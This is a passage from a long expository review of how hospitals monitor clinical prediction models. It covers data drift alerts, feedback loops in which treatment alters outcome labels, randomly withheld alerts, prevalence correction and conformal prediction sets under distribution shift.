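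The average AUROC stayed fairly stable through the first wave of COVID-19, but the data test raised an alert some time after the disease arrived and another after the wave ended. The second alert makes sense because the test always compared images only a few months apart, so a return to normal also counted as a change.

Kore and colleagues conclude that a model's performance is a poor indicator of data drift. But a hospital needs to know whether data drift is a good indicator of performance. In this case, the alert came without any visible loss in ranking.

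That doesn't prove the drift was harmless. The AUROC is often the last measure to show a problem, and in Williams and colleagues' emergency-department study it held up while the bed forecast got much worse. An average over 14 findings can also hide a decline in one of them. When Kore and colleagues simulated an influx of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some individual findings changed more.

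The labels are another weak point. The researchers used software called CheXpert to extract them from radiologists' reports, and Rotalinti and colleagues list it as a source of inconsistent labels when a report's wording is ambiguous. Kore and colleagues say the labels may drift along with the images if a new disease changes how radiologists write, and they give this as a reason to monitor the data even when labels are plentiful.

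The article gives another such reason, which applies to hospitals that check a model on a small labelled sample. Suppose a hospital's patients are 90% men, so each month it checks 90 of the model's alerts for men and 10 for women. It finds 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. If the population then becomes 90% women and the hospital keeps sampling as before, it will still find 9%, but the true share of false alerts will be about 19%. (The article gives 23%, which doesn't match its own counts.) With a drift alert about patients' sex, the hospital would know to change its sample.

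### What silence means in a small hospital

A drift test can also miss a large change if it has too few images. Kore and colleagues tested this by replacing part of the recent sample with images of men. With 4,000 images in each group, the test gave a significant result once they replaced 40%. If half the original patients were men, that would raise the share of men to 70%. With 500 images in each group, the test never came close to significance, even when they replaced half the sample.

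The test had detected the shift caused by COVID-19 with 500 images, presumably because the pandemic changed the X-rays far more than a different mix of men and women would. A large radiology department may produce 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could take months. A small hospital's model may therefore have been reading X-rays from the new kind of patient for most of a year before the test can detect a moderate change.

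The test's sensitivity also varied between groups of patients. It detected a change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced only 5% of the sample, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. Between inpatients and outpatients, the rarer group was harder to detect, which contradicted their first idea that rare groups might be easier. A hospital therefore can't assume that a monitor sensitive to one kind of change will be sensitive to another.

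### A change that can't affect the predictions

In the COVID-19 study, nobody could be certain whether the drift had done any harm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) avoided that uncertainty by constructing a change that could not affect the model's predictions, then checking whether it still triggered alerts.

The construction relies on how an image classifier produces its answer. The network first converts an X-ray into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and then calculates each output as a weighted sum of those numbers. Imagine a tiny classifier with only two numbers, a and b, and one output:

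output = 2a + b

An image represented by a = 3 and b = 5 gives an output of 11. If its representation changes to a = 4 and b = 3, the output is still 11, so the change doesn't affect the prediction.

Badea and colleagues tested two public chest X-ray classifiers, each of which represents an image internally as 1,024 numbers and computes 18 outputs from them. Because there are far more numbers than outputs, the numbers can change in many ways while every output stays the same. The researchers applied changes of this kind, in three sizes, to each classifier, and the outputs moved by less than a trillionth, which is rounding error. A monitor on the internal representation raised an alert in all six tests, while a monitor on the outputs never did. The changes were within the range that ordinary image distortions produced.

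Each time the representation alarm went off, the numbers had changed, but the classifier had not become less accurate.

### Thirty ways to distort an X-ray

Badea and colleagues also distorted the images in ten ways, such as adding brightness, blur or noise, rotating the image, or blocking its centre, each at three strengths. For each of the 30 conditions and both classifiers, they compared 200 distorted images with 200 reference images. The representation monitor went off in 97% of comparisons and the output monitor in 52%. On undistorted images, each went off in only one or two of 30 tests, so the extra alarms were not simply false alarms.

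Many of the distortions did little damage, most clearly in two more classifiers that the researchers tested later. For these two, the representation monitor went off in 57 of 60 cases, but the Brier score rose by no more than 0.0006 in at least half of the cases. In the original pair of classifiers, the distortions reduced the expected calibration error in 22 of 60 cases.

Natural changes are less one-sided than the constructed one. By one geometric measure, about 87% of the change that a typical distortion caused in the representation lay in directions that don't affect the five outputs under study. The remaining 13% is more than 25 times what a change in a random direction would give. Real distortions therefore tend to affect the features that the classifier uses, so a representation alarm has some value.

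A more useful monitor would show how much harm a change has done. Badea and colleagues tested whether the size of each signal could predict how much a previously unseen kind of distortion harmed the other classifier. The table gives the prediction error divided by the error from always guessing the average harm, so a value below 1 is better than guessing.

| Signal | Worse Brier score | Worse calibration error | Lower AUROC |
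|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average predicted probabilities | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| Change in the whole distribution of probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Change in the internal representation | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 |

The average predicted probability is the best guide to worsening calibration but the worst guide to worsening ranking, and the opposite is true of the model's internal representation. Comparing the whole distribution of probabilities did better than guessing on all three measures, so it is a sensible choice for a hospital that can run only one label-free monitor. But the researchers planned only the Brier comparison in advance, so the calibration and ranking results are more tentative.

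The study has serious limits. Making an image brighter or blurrier only crudely imitates a new scanner or a new kind of patient. The researchers had also required both classifiers to reach an average AUROC of 0.75 on the new images. The classifiers reached only 0.733 and 0.714, but the researchers used them anyway and disclosed this. A weak classifier has less accuracy to lose, so the predictions of harm might look different for a good one.

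The two later classifiers did pass 0.75, and the constructed change again set off every representation alarm and no output alarm. That result follows from the mathematics, so it doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. The finding that representations can't predict a worsening Brier score is less certain, because in the two later classifiers representations predicted this better than guessing.

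The later pair also showed the opposite failure, in which a monitor misses changes that make predictions worse. Of six deliberate shifts to the outputs, the output monitor detected the four largest, and the Brier score worsened in those cases. The representation monitor detected none of them. A hospital that relied on the representation monitor alone would have missed these shifts while receiving alarms for changes that had no effect.

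### When good treatment makes a model look worse

Some labels change once a hospital starts using the model, which complicates the reasonable case for relying on labels alone. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 ward patients and flags 100, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra care. Another 10 deteriorate among the 900 it doesn't flag. Staff respond to every alert, and their treatment prevents 20 of the 40 deteriorations among flagged patients.

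| | No one responds to alerts | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Alerts that appear right | 40% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Observed outcomes ÷ predicted outcomes | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The model gives the same patients the same scores in both columns, but by the usual measures its precision halves, it catches a smaller share of the cases and it badly overestimates risk. Its AUROC also falls, because treatment prevents outcomes mainly among the patients it ranked highest. A cumulative sum chart would soon raise an alarm, and retraining the model in response would cause the harm described earlier for the sepsis model.

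Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) make the general argument in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better a model and the treatment that follows it are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They add that refitting the model may not be the best response.

A count of outcomes can't distinguish this effect from a real decline in the model. If 20 of 100 flagged patients deteriorate, 40 may have been at risk and the staff prevented half the cases, or 25 may have been at risk and the staff prevented five. It's also possible that only 20 were at risk and the staff prevented none, in which case the model has become half as precise.

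The count can also improve because patients are receiving worse care. If nurses tire of the alerts and stop responding, the number of flagged patients who deteriorate goes back up from 20 to 40, and on the monitoring chart the model appears to have recovered.

This problem is more serious for some labels than for others. A radiologist's response to a brain-bleed detector can't change whether there was blood on the scan, so the label stays valid as long as the person assigning it doesn't simply follow the detector. But alerts for death, readmission or deterioration are meant to help staff prevent those outcomes, so the response can change the label. Outcome monitoring is therefore more trustworthy for models that diagnose a condition the patient already has than for models that predict one that staff can prevent.

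### When treatment makes a wrong prediction come true

Acting on a prediction can also make an inaccurate model look accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital requires at least a 10% chance before it offers a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. The death appears to confirm the prediction, although the patient might have survived on the machine.

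Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of feedback with 31,269 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Their models began with a false-positive rate of 20%, wrongly predicting death for one survivor in five. Whenever a simulated doctor trusted one of these wrong predictions, the researchers changed the patient's record from survival to death. They then updated each model on the altered records, reset its threshold to aim for the same false-positive rate, and tested it on unaltered records.

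When doctors always trusted the model, the false-positive rate kept rising with each update. In a test with one type of model, the AUROC stayed level throughout. Updating only on the newest records was among the worst strategies, because every update gave more weight to deaths that the model had caused. In another test, a model trained on the earliest years and never updated did better than one updated every year with feedback. Without feedback, the model updated every year did clearly better than the old one.

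A monitor that used the altered records would have missed the problem, because every wrong prediction that doctors followed would count as correct. Adam and colleagues therefore suggest watching for a sudden rise in sensitivity after a model goes into use, as a possible warning sign. This check is easy to run, although sensitivity can also rise for harmless reasons, such as a change in the mix of patients.

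Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst case, and it probably is. Few doctors would withdraw treatment from every patient with a high score, and the false-positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors trusted the model less. But the simulation shows that a model's influence on outcomes can raise or lower its apparent accuracy, so a hospital can't correct for that influence by always assuming the model is better than it looks.

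### Simulated hospitals that act on one alert in twenty

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) tested whether the effect is negligible when staff act on few alerts. They used records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems and a model that predicted death after admission to intensive care. In the mildest version of the test, they assumed that staff prevented 5% of the deaths the model had correctly predicted, and changed those records to survival before retraining the model.

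After one retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to find 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 44% to 27%. Over all the retrainings, average specificity was 60% when the model had no effect on care, 48% when staff prevented 5% of the predicted deaths, and 41% when they prevented half. Most of the loss was already present at 5%, the lowest rate of prevention.

This effect is surprisingly large for so few saved patients, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also included neglect, by changing 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly classified as low risk from survivors to deaths. If 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model correctly flags 90 of them, preventing 5% of those deaths changes four or five records. The model also correctly clears about 400 survivors, and neglect changes about four of their records to deaths. The comparison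 without any effect on care seems to have left out neglect. If so, a good part of the drop may come from these unexpected deaths and not from successful treatment.

In a second simulation, a kidney-injury model helped staff prevent some injuries and some of the deaths that would have followed, which changed the labels used to train a later mortality model. Of the 1,074 deaths in that model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When staff prevented half of the correctly predicted injuries, the records contained 185 fewer deaths. The mortality model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 63% to 54%. A team monitoring only the mortality model could not have told that a different model had changed its outcomes.

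Neither Adam and colleagues nor Vaid and colleagues measured the simplest case, in which the model stays locked and only its apparent accuracy changes. The support for that case is arithmetic and an argument by Lenert and colleagues. The arithmetic is sound, but how far apparent accuracy falls in a real hospital depends on how often staff respond to the model's predictions and how well the treatment works.

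Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to record which predictions staff acted on, because a model's effect may otherwise be impossible to measure. The MedLog record described earlier has a field for this. But the record alone doesn't solve the problem, because performance only partly recovered when the researchers gave their models information on which patients had received an intervention, or removed those patients from the data.

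### Estimating the risk without treatment

Lenert and colleagues recommend including treatments in the model. In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues reply that this isn't enough, and that an alert should show the risk a patient would face if nobody intervened, which they call the treatment-naïve risk. A model trained on ordinary records mixes that risk with the effects of whatever treatment similar patients received, so it can score high-risk patients too low.

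A hospital could apply the same idea to monitoring by comparing the model's predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. Flagged patients whom staff did not treat are the obvious source for that estimate, but they are rarely typical of all flagged patients, because staff choose whom to treat. Suppose that half of 100 flagged patients look severely ill and half look mildly ill, and that staff treat 80% of the severe group and 20% of the mild group. The untreated patients would then include 10 who look severely ill and 40 who look mildly ill.

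| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Not treated | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Deteriorated without treatment | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Scaled up to the whole group | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Among the untreated patients, 14 of 50 (28%) deteriorated. The true risk without treatment is 40%, so comparing the model's predictions with the 28% rate would make a sound model look much too pessimistic. Weighting each untreated patient to represent all similar patients corrects this. An untreated severe patient counts five times because only one in five severe patients went untreated, and an untreated mild patient counts 1.25 times. The weighted total is 40 of 100, which matches the true risk.

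This method works only if the record contains whatever made staff decide to treat. A nurse may call a doctor because a patient looks grey, and the health record may not mention it. The method also fails if staff treat every severe patient, because the data then contain no untreated severe patients. It is harder to apply when treatment and illness affect each other from hour to hour, which Sperrin and colleagues say ordinary regression can't handle.

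A simpler option is to monitor only patients for whom the model gave no alert. No alert changed these patients' care, so if the number who deteriorate rises from 10 to 20 in 900, the model may be missing more cases, or the patients may have become sicker. This check needs no causal modelling, but it can't show whether the model gives more false alarms. It also assumes that staff don't pay less attention to patients without an alert, the neglect that Vaid and colleagues simulated.

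### Withholding alerts at random

The most reliable way to find out what happens without an alert is to withhold some alerts at random. The model still scores every patient, but the software doesn't notify anyone about perhaps one in ten flagged patients. Because the choice is random, flagged patients with and without alerts are alike on average, even in unrecorded ways. If 40% of those without an alert deteriorate, the model's precision under ordinary care is still 40%, even if far fewer of those with an alert deteriorate. The difference between the groups also shows whether the alert helps.

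Some patients could deteriorate because their alerts were withheld. In the example, alerts prevent 20 deteriorations per 100 flagged patients. A hospital would need to withhold about 140 alerts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in precision from 40% to 30%, using a single test at the 5% level. Withholding them would lead to 21 to 28 preventable deteriorations. If the hospital withheld one alert in ten, it would need about 1,400 flagged patients to reach 140 withheld alerts.

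The ethical problem with withholding alerts grows as the need to withhold them grows. The alerts make precision look 20 points too low because they save 20 patients in 100, and withholding the alerts puts those same patients at risk. If the alerts had no effect, withholding them would be harmless but also unnecessary, because the ordinary outcome count would be accurate.

Adam and colleagues argue that clinics would not accept randomisation in general, because two similar patients might get different results and clinicians would then stop trusting the model. This seems too pessimistic for a new alert whose benefit nobody has shown. Hospitals accept randomised trials of new treatments because the benefit of those treatments is also unproven, and a randomised launch would measure the model's accuracy and its benefit together. The objection is much stronger once a trial has shown that the alert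 saves lives.

A hospital can limit the harm from withholding alerts in several ways. It can withhold them only from patients just above the alert threshold, who benefit least, although this doesn't measure the model's accuracy for patients at the highest risk. It can withhold them only where missing an alert does little harm, as the Oralytics team could with its prompts about brushing teeth. Or it can run a new model silently before launch, as the Texas cancer hospital did for 77 days. A silent period measures accuracy before alerts can influence care, and it doesn't take alerts away from anyone, but it can't detect drift that happens later.

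### What each side accepts, and the missing study

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kore and colleagues argue for monitoring the data, but they also say that monitoring performance "is a must" and accept that a hospital with perfect labels would not need drift detection for safety. Lenert and colleagues and Sperrin and colleagues explain why outcomes mislead, but still want hospitals to monitor performance. Badea and colleagues recommend monitoring representations, outputs and delayed labels, because each provides different information.

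The evidence supports treating an alert as a reason to investigate, not as a finding of harm. This applies to both data alerts and outcome alerts on models whose predictions staff act on. The remaining dispute is about how often an alert indicates harm, and nobody has a good figure for that. In the Toronto study, discrimination often fell after a detected shift. At Clalit, the effect on predictions was small, and in the chest X-ray experiments, many shifts had little effect.

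Badea and colleagues want the next study to use stronger classifiers, new images from a later period or another hospital, and labels collected during the study. Such a study would answer much of the question for models that read images. For models that predict preventable events, the study would also need to withhold some of the model's alerts about patients at random, because treatment prompted by those alerts would otherwise distort the labels by preventing some of the events.

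Such a study would have to be large because it would count alerts rather than patients. If about 30% of alerts mean harm, researchers need roughly 80 alerts to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. A hospital that gets four alerts a year would take 20 years to collect them, so many hospitals would have to take part and set their alert limits and their definition of harm in advance. They would also have to check performance during periods without alerts to count the declines that the monitors missed.

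*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns that a conventional trial usually takes a year or more, by which time the model may be out of date. For example, it reports that models trained on the old definition of sepsis performed erratically after the international definition changed in 2016. Hospitals could instead continuously randomise a small share of alerts and analyse each version of the model separately, but each version would need enough withheld alerts of its own.

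## Does the stated uncertainty stay right when patients change?

A drift alert goes to the people who maintain a model, while the doctor sees a probability, an interval or a short list of diagnoses based on data from past patients. If the patients have changed since then, the display can be wrong but look the same.

### Correcting a score when a disease becomes rarer

In the earlier complication example, a score of 30% corresponded to a risk of about 17% after prevalence fell from 10% to 5%. The correction uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

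| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of the complication before | 0.10 ÷ 0.90 | 0.111 |
| Odds of the complication now | 0.05 ÷ 0.95 | 0.053 |
| Correction factor | new odds ÷ old odds | 0.474 |
| Odds for a score of 30% | 0.30 ÷ 0.70 | 0.429 |
| Corrected odds | 0.429 × 0.474 | 0.203 |
| Corrected risk | 0.203 ÷ 1.203 | 16.9% |

By Bayes' theorem, a patient's odds are the odds for the whole population multiplied by the strength of the evidence in her inputs. Only the population's odds have changed, so every score can be corrected by multiplying its odds by the same factor. A score of 90% becomes 81%, and a score of 10% becomes 5%. When a disease becomes more common, the correction raises the scores. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model moves from a hospital with 10% sepsis to one with 20%, so the factor is 2.25 and a score of 30% should be 49%.

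Displaying an interval doesn't prevent this error. Suppose the display had shown 30% with a range of 20% to 42%. The true risk of 17% would be below that range, while the corrected range would be about 11% to 26%. Training on more patients from the earlier period would only have narrowed the range around the wrong number.

The correction can also make scores less accurate. If prevalence fell because the hospital now admits fewer high-risk patients, patients with a score of 30% may still have a 30% risk, and the correction would understate that risk by almost half. Before applying the correction, a hospital with recent outcomes can check calibration in the large, which compares the average predicted risk with the observed event rate.

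### Why a promised 90% can slip

Conformal prediction also depends on past patients. The 90% guarantee in the brain-scan example requires new scans to resemble the 99 calibration scans, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If a new scanner makes the model less sure of the correct diagnoses, more than 10% of the new scores will be above the old cut-off.

Coverage can fall even if the model works as well as before for every kind of patient. Suppose the sets contain the true answer for 95% of patients on ordinary wards and 70% of patients in intensive care. If 80% of the calibration patients were on ordinary wards and 20% were in intensive care, overall coverage was 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%. If half the patients now come from intensive care, coverage falls to 0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 70% = 82.5%.

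Mehrtens and colleagues found that their prediction sets for medical images met the target on images like those used for calibration but missed it on images from a different source. The sets also missed the target when the researchers resampled the original images to change the mix of diagnoses. The researchers recommend collecting a new calibration set for each clinic. This is the most direct repair, but it requires confirmed diagnoses from the new patients.

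### Models that agree and are wrong

An ensemble's spread shows how much a prediction depends on the random starting points of its networks, but not how far the prediction is from the truth. If five networks were trained on patients treated before a new drug arrived, they can all estimate a patient's risk at 30% when the drug has cut it to 15%. In the brain-bleed study, the outputs of five submodels of different designs all matched the detector's wrong answer in nearly a quarter of its errors.

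*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known early test of stated uncertainty under drift. The test used photographs, text and advertising data, not patient data. The researchers distorted the photographs in 16 ways at five strengths, and accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions got stronger.

Temperature scaling gave good calibration on slightly distorted photographs, but its calibration error rose significantly as the distortion increased. Ensembles of ten networks stayed the best calibrated under strong distortion, though they got worse too. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit, while a single larger network gave none. With most methods, networks trained on handwritten digits gave confident answers even for images that weren't digits.

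*Trust Issues* (2020) reports that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in medical tabular data.

### Tests on patients from other hospitals

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) developed five models of chronic kidney disease using records from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, then tested them on 97 patients in Boston.

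| Measure | Vellore test patients | Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| Expected calibration error after correction | 0.00–0.02 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Coverage of conformal sets (target 90%) | 80–98% | 21–25% |

This is weak evidence about ordinary drift. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them with typical Vellore values. The models ranked the Boston patients barely better than chance, and no hospital should use a model in that state. Prevalence also differed, at 62.5% in Vellore and 23.7% in Boston, but that explains little of the failure, because correcting the odds for this difference would only reduce a score of 99% to about 95%.

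In the study, the logistic regression gave every Boston patient a single answer, which would look like certainty to a doctor, but it was right for only 23.7% of them. Exactly that share had kidney disease, so the model had probably labelled everyone as diseased. Another model, XGBoost, returned an empty set for about half the patients, which would at least have warned the doctor. Conformal sets can therefore reveal unfamiliar patients, but hospitals can't rely on them to do so.

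A much larger study found that average coverage can stay close to its target when prediction sets are used at new hospitals. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 hospitals to predict whether patients would die in hospital. The sets were calibrated at some hospitals and tested at others. With XGBoost, they contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients, close to the 90% target.

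Among patients who died, however, only 16.1% had a set that included death. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the sets could miss most deaths and still come close to the overall target. This can happen without drift, but it means a hospital could monitor overall coverage and still miss a serious failure.

You et al. also multiplied every patient's predicted odds by 4 and recalibrated the prediction sets. The ranking of patients stayed the same and overall coverage barely changed, but coverage of deaths rose to 59.3%. When they divided the odds by 4, coverage of deaths fell to 2.4%. The prevalence correction also multiplies all the odds by one factor, so a hospital that applies it should recalibrate the sets and check their coverage separately for each outcome. Setting cut-offs by risk and outcome together raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then got a set containing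 both survival and death.

Averages across hospitals can also hide errors. The researchers tried setting separate cut-offs for patients with and without a certain measurement. With logistic regression, this brought coverage in the worse-covered group about 1.9 percentage points closer to the target when they pooled all the test hospitals. Within individual hospitals, the average gain was only about half a point, mostly because low coverage at one hospital had cancelled out high coverage at another in the pooled figure. A vendor's report of 90% coverage across all its customers is therefore little assurance for any one of them.

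### Reweighting the calibration patients

If only the mix of patients has changed, a hospital can correct its conformal prediction sets without outcomes from new patients. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration patient by how common such patients are now divided by how common they were in the calibration data.

In the example above, each intensive-care patient gets a weight of 0.50 ÷ 0.20 = 2.5 and each ward patient gets 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625. Of 100 calibration patients, the old cut-off covered 76 on the wards and 14 in intensive care. Their combined weight is 76 × 0.625 + 14 × 2.5 = 82.5 out of 100, matching the drop in coverage. The analyst raises the cut-off until the patients below it account for 90% of the total weight. The exact method also adds a weight for the new patient, as if her score were above all the others,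 which raises the cut-off slightly more.

For a full health record, the analyst can't look these ratios up in a table, but can estimate them by training a classifier to tell new patients from calibration patients, as some drift monitors already do. If the classifier gives a patient probability p of being new, that patient's weight is proportional to p ÷ (1 − p). Tibshirani and colleagues tested this method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. Coverage was 90.2% without a shift, fell to 82.2% with one, and rose to 91.0% when they used estimated weights.

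Reweighting makes the cut-off less precise because a few patients carry much of the weight. The effective number of calibration patients is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, that is 100² ÷ 156.25, so the 100 patients provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted patients.

The method also needs some old patients who resemble the new ones. If a hospital opens a children's ward and its calibration set has no children, the method has no similar patients to weight more heavily. The method also assumes that the same inputs still carry the same risk, so it can't correct for a new treatment.

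*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same approach for a pure change in prevalence, with weights based on the outcome. In the complication example, patients with the complication would get a weight of 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5, and the others would get 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06. The ratio of these weights is 0.474, the factor that corrected the scores.

### Updating the sets after each outcome

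When a hospital doesn't know what has changed, it can adjust the sets according to how often they turn out wrong. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this with one line:

a_(t+1) = a_t + g(a − err_t)

Here a is the target error rate, such as 10%, and a_t is the rate the software uses to set the cut-off for patient t. After her diagnosis arrives, err_t is 1 if her set missed it and 0 if it didn't. The step size g controls how fast the cut-off moves. With g = 0.005 and the 99 calibration scans from earlier, the first few patients might look like this:

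| Patient | a_t | Did the set miss? | Change to a_t | Position of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | No | +0.05 points | 90th score |
| 2 | 10.05% | Yes | −0.45 points | 90th score |
| 3 | 9.60% | Yes | −0.45 points | 91st score |
| 4 | 9.15% | Not yet known | | 91st score |

Each miss makes later sets longer, and nine correct sets undo the effect of one miss. If a_t falls below zero, the software includes every possible diagnosis until a_t recovers.

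This works for any kind of drift, including a new treatment, because it responds to the errors themselves. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the guarantee is weaker, since it covers only the average over the whole stream of patients. Starting from a 10% rate, the average error after T patients is within 0.905 ÷ (0.005 × T) of the target. That allows a deviation of 18 percentage points after 1,000 patients and just under 2 after 10,000. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the display erratic. With a step of g = 0.05, three misses in a row would make the next patient's list include every diagnosis.

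Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, where the outcome arrives the next day. It kept coverage near the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed sets failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Many medical outcomes take much longer to appear, so the update would lag behind the current patients. Treatment can also distort the update. If a set contains only "sepsis" and early antibiotics prevent it, the software counts a useful warning as a miss.

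The sets may not be much use even when coverage recovers. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined models before and during COVID-19, using tabular data that were probably not clinical. Coverage ranged from 84% to nearly 100% in validation and from 12% to 100% later. Adaptive updating restored the average but made the sets substantially less informative. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, many more patients would get "either" as the result.

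### How WATCH separates mild shifts from serious ones

The scores behind conformal sets can also trigger a drift alert. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) calculates a p-value for each new patient once her outcome is known. This p-value is the share of scores, including hers, that are at least as high as hers, with ties broken at random. A 90% set misses the true answer when the p-value is 0.1 or lower. If nothing has changed, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so a run of low values is evidence that the model is doing worse than on the calibration patients.

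As in the confidence sequences described earlier, the alert depends on how much money a hypothetical gambler makes by betting on this evidence. A bet on low values multiplies her money by 1.5 − p, which is 1.4 when p is 0.1 and 0.6 when p is 0.9. If the alert goes off when she reaches 100 times her starting stake, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. Fourteen patients in a row with a value of 0.1 would trigger it. WATCH spreads the stake over several bets, so it would usually need somewhat more patients.

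An ordinary monitor of this kind reacts to any change, including a harmless one. WATCH therefore runs a second monitor on the inputs alone. When that monitor detects a change, the software starts to reweight the calibration patients, much as Tibshirani and colleagues do, and continues to test whether the reweighted scores fit the new outcomes. Prinster and colleagues illustrate the possible results with a sepsis model that uses only age:

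| Inputs changed? | Alert after reweighting? | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Mild shift that reweighting can handle | More young adults, whom the model knows well |
| Yes | Yes | Patients too unlike the old ones | A much older population |
| No | Yes | Concept drift | A new microbe that is severe in children |

WATCH was tested on data that included a US survey of medical spending. After a simulated harmless shift, coverage stayed above 90%. The ordinary monitor still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not, and its intervals became narrower. In a test of harmful concept drift on the same survey, WATCH raised the alarm after an average of 116 observations, compared with 537 for a method from Podkopaev and Ramdas with a similarly strict limit on false alarms. Under a looser limit, the two methods were close, at 102 and 111.

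WATCH's diagnosis of a shift is less certain when the inputs and their link to the outcome change together. COVID-19 brought hospitals different patients and a new disease, and WATCH would probably have attributed this to unfamiliar inputs even if the link between inputs and outcome had changed too. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that a shift may depend on which patients came before but not on their order. The paper's first four versions omitted this assumption, but the correction does not affect the experiments. Prinster and colleagues leave use in real hospitals to future work. In that setting, the main monitor would have to wait for outcomes like any other.

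### Should an open alert change the display?

Each of these repairs depends on information from monitoring. The prevalence correction needs the new prevalence, reweighting needs recent inputs, and adaptive updating needs outcomes. An uncertainty display therefore can't stay reliable unless it is connected to the monitoring system. One proposal is for an open drift alert to automatically change or withdraw the displayed confidence. There seems to be no study of such a display, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on what researchers know about alerts.

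Withdrawing the display at every alert would probably be too cautious. In the chest X-ray tests by Badea and colleagues, many alerts occurred when the predictions had worsened only a little. Suppose a hospital has four alerts a year, each takes three weeks to resolve, and 30% of them coincide with real harm to the predictions. Doctors would lose the display for 12 weeks a year, and on average it would have been working properly for more than eight of those weeks.

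A better rule would match the change on the screen to what the hospital has established:

| What monitoring has found | What the display could show |
|---|---|
| An input has changed, and outcomes are not yet available | The usual probability, with a warning that names the input and no claim of 90% coverage |
| Only the prevalence has changed | The corrected probability |
| Only the mix of patients has changed | The same probability, with reweighted sets |
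| Outcomes show that the probabilities are wrong, for unknown reasons | The patient's rank on the ward, without a probability |

Showing the rank is reasonable because ranking often stays accurate when calibration fails, as it did in the kidney-injury models. The hospital should check this first, since the Boston patients' ranks would have been worthless. Removing only the interval would be a mistake, because the doctor would still see the wrong 30%, with no indication of uncertainty. If the hospital corrects the displayed risk, it also has to apply the correction to the alert threshold. Otherwise the software would alert on a raw score of 30%, above a threshold of 20%, while the screen showed a risk of 17%.

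Input alerts alone can't show whether the displayed probabilities are still accurate. Badea and colleagues warn against treating stable outputs as proof of safety, and a new treatment can make every probability too high without changing the inputs. So the screen should give the date when someone last compared the probabilities with outcomes, even when no alert is open. If that was two years ago, the doctor has reason to doubt the 30% even though no monitor has detected a change.

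## Do clinicians decide better when they see uncertainty?

An accurate, up-to-date uncertainty display helps patients only if clinicians make better decisions when they see it. Clinicians should accept the model's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Trust is a poor measure of this, because a clinician who trusts every output more will also accept more of the wrong ones.

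Studies that measure trust usually rely on clinicians' own ratings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. In 41 of those 57, clinicians rated their own trust, and only 6 checked whether trust matched the AI's accuracy. Strong and colleagues warn that a rise in reported trust is not evidence that clinicians rely on the AI appropriately.

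AI can improve some decisions and make others worse, so a fair count includes both. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points.

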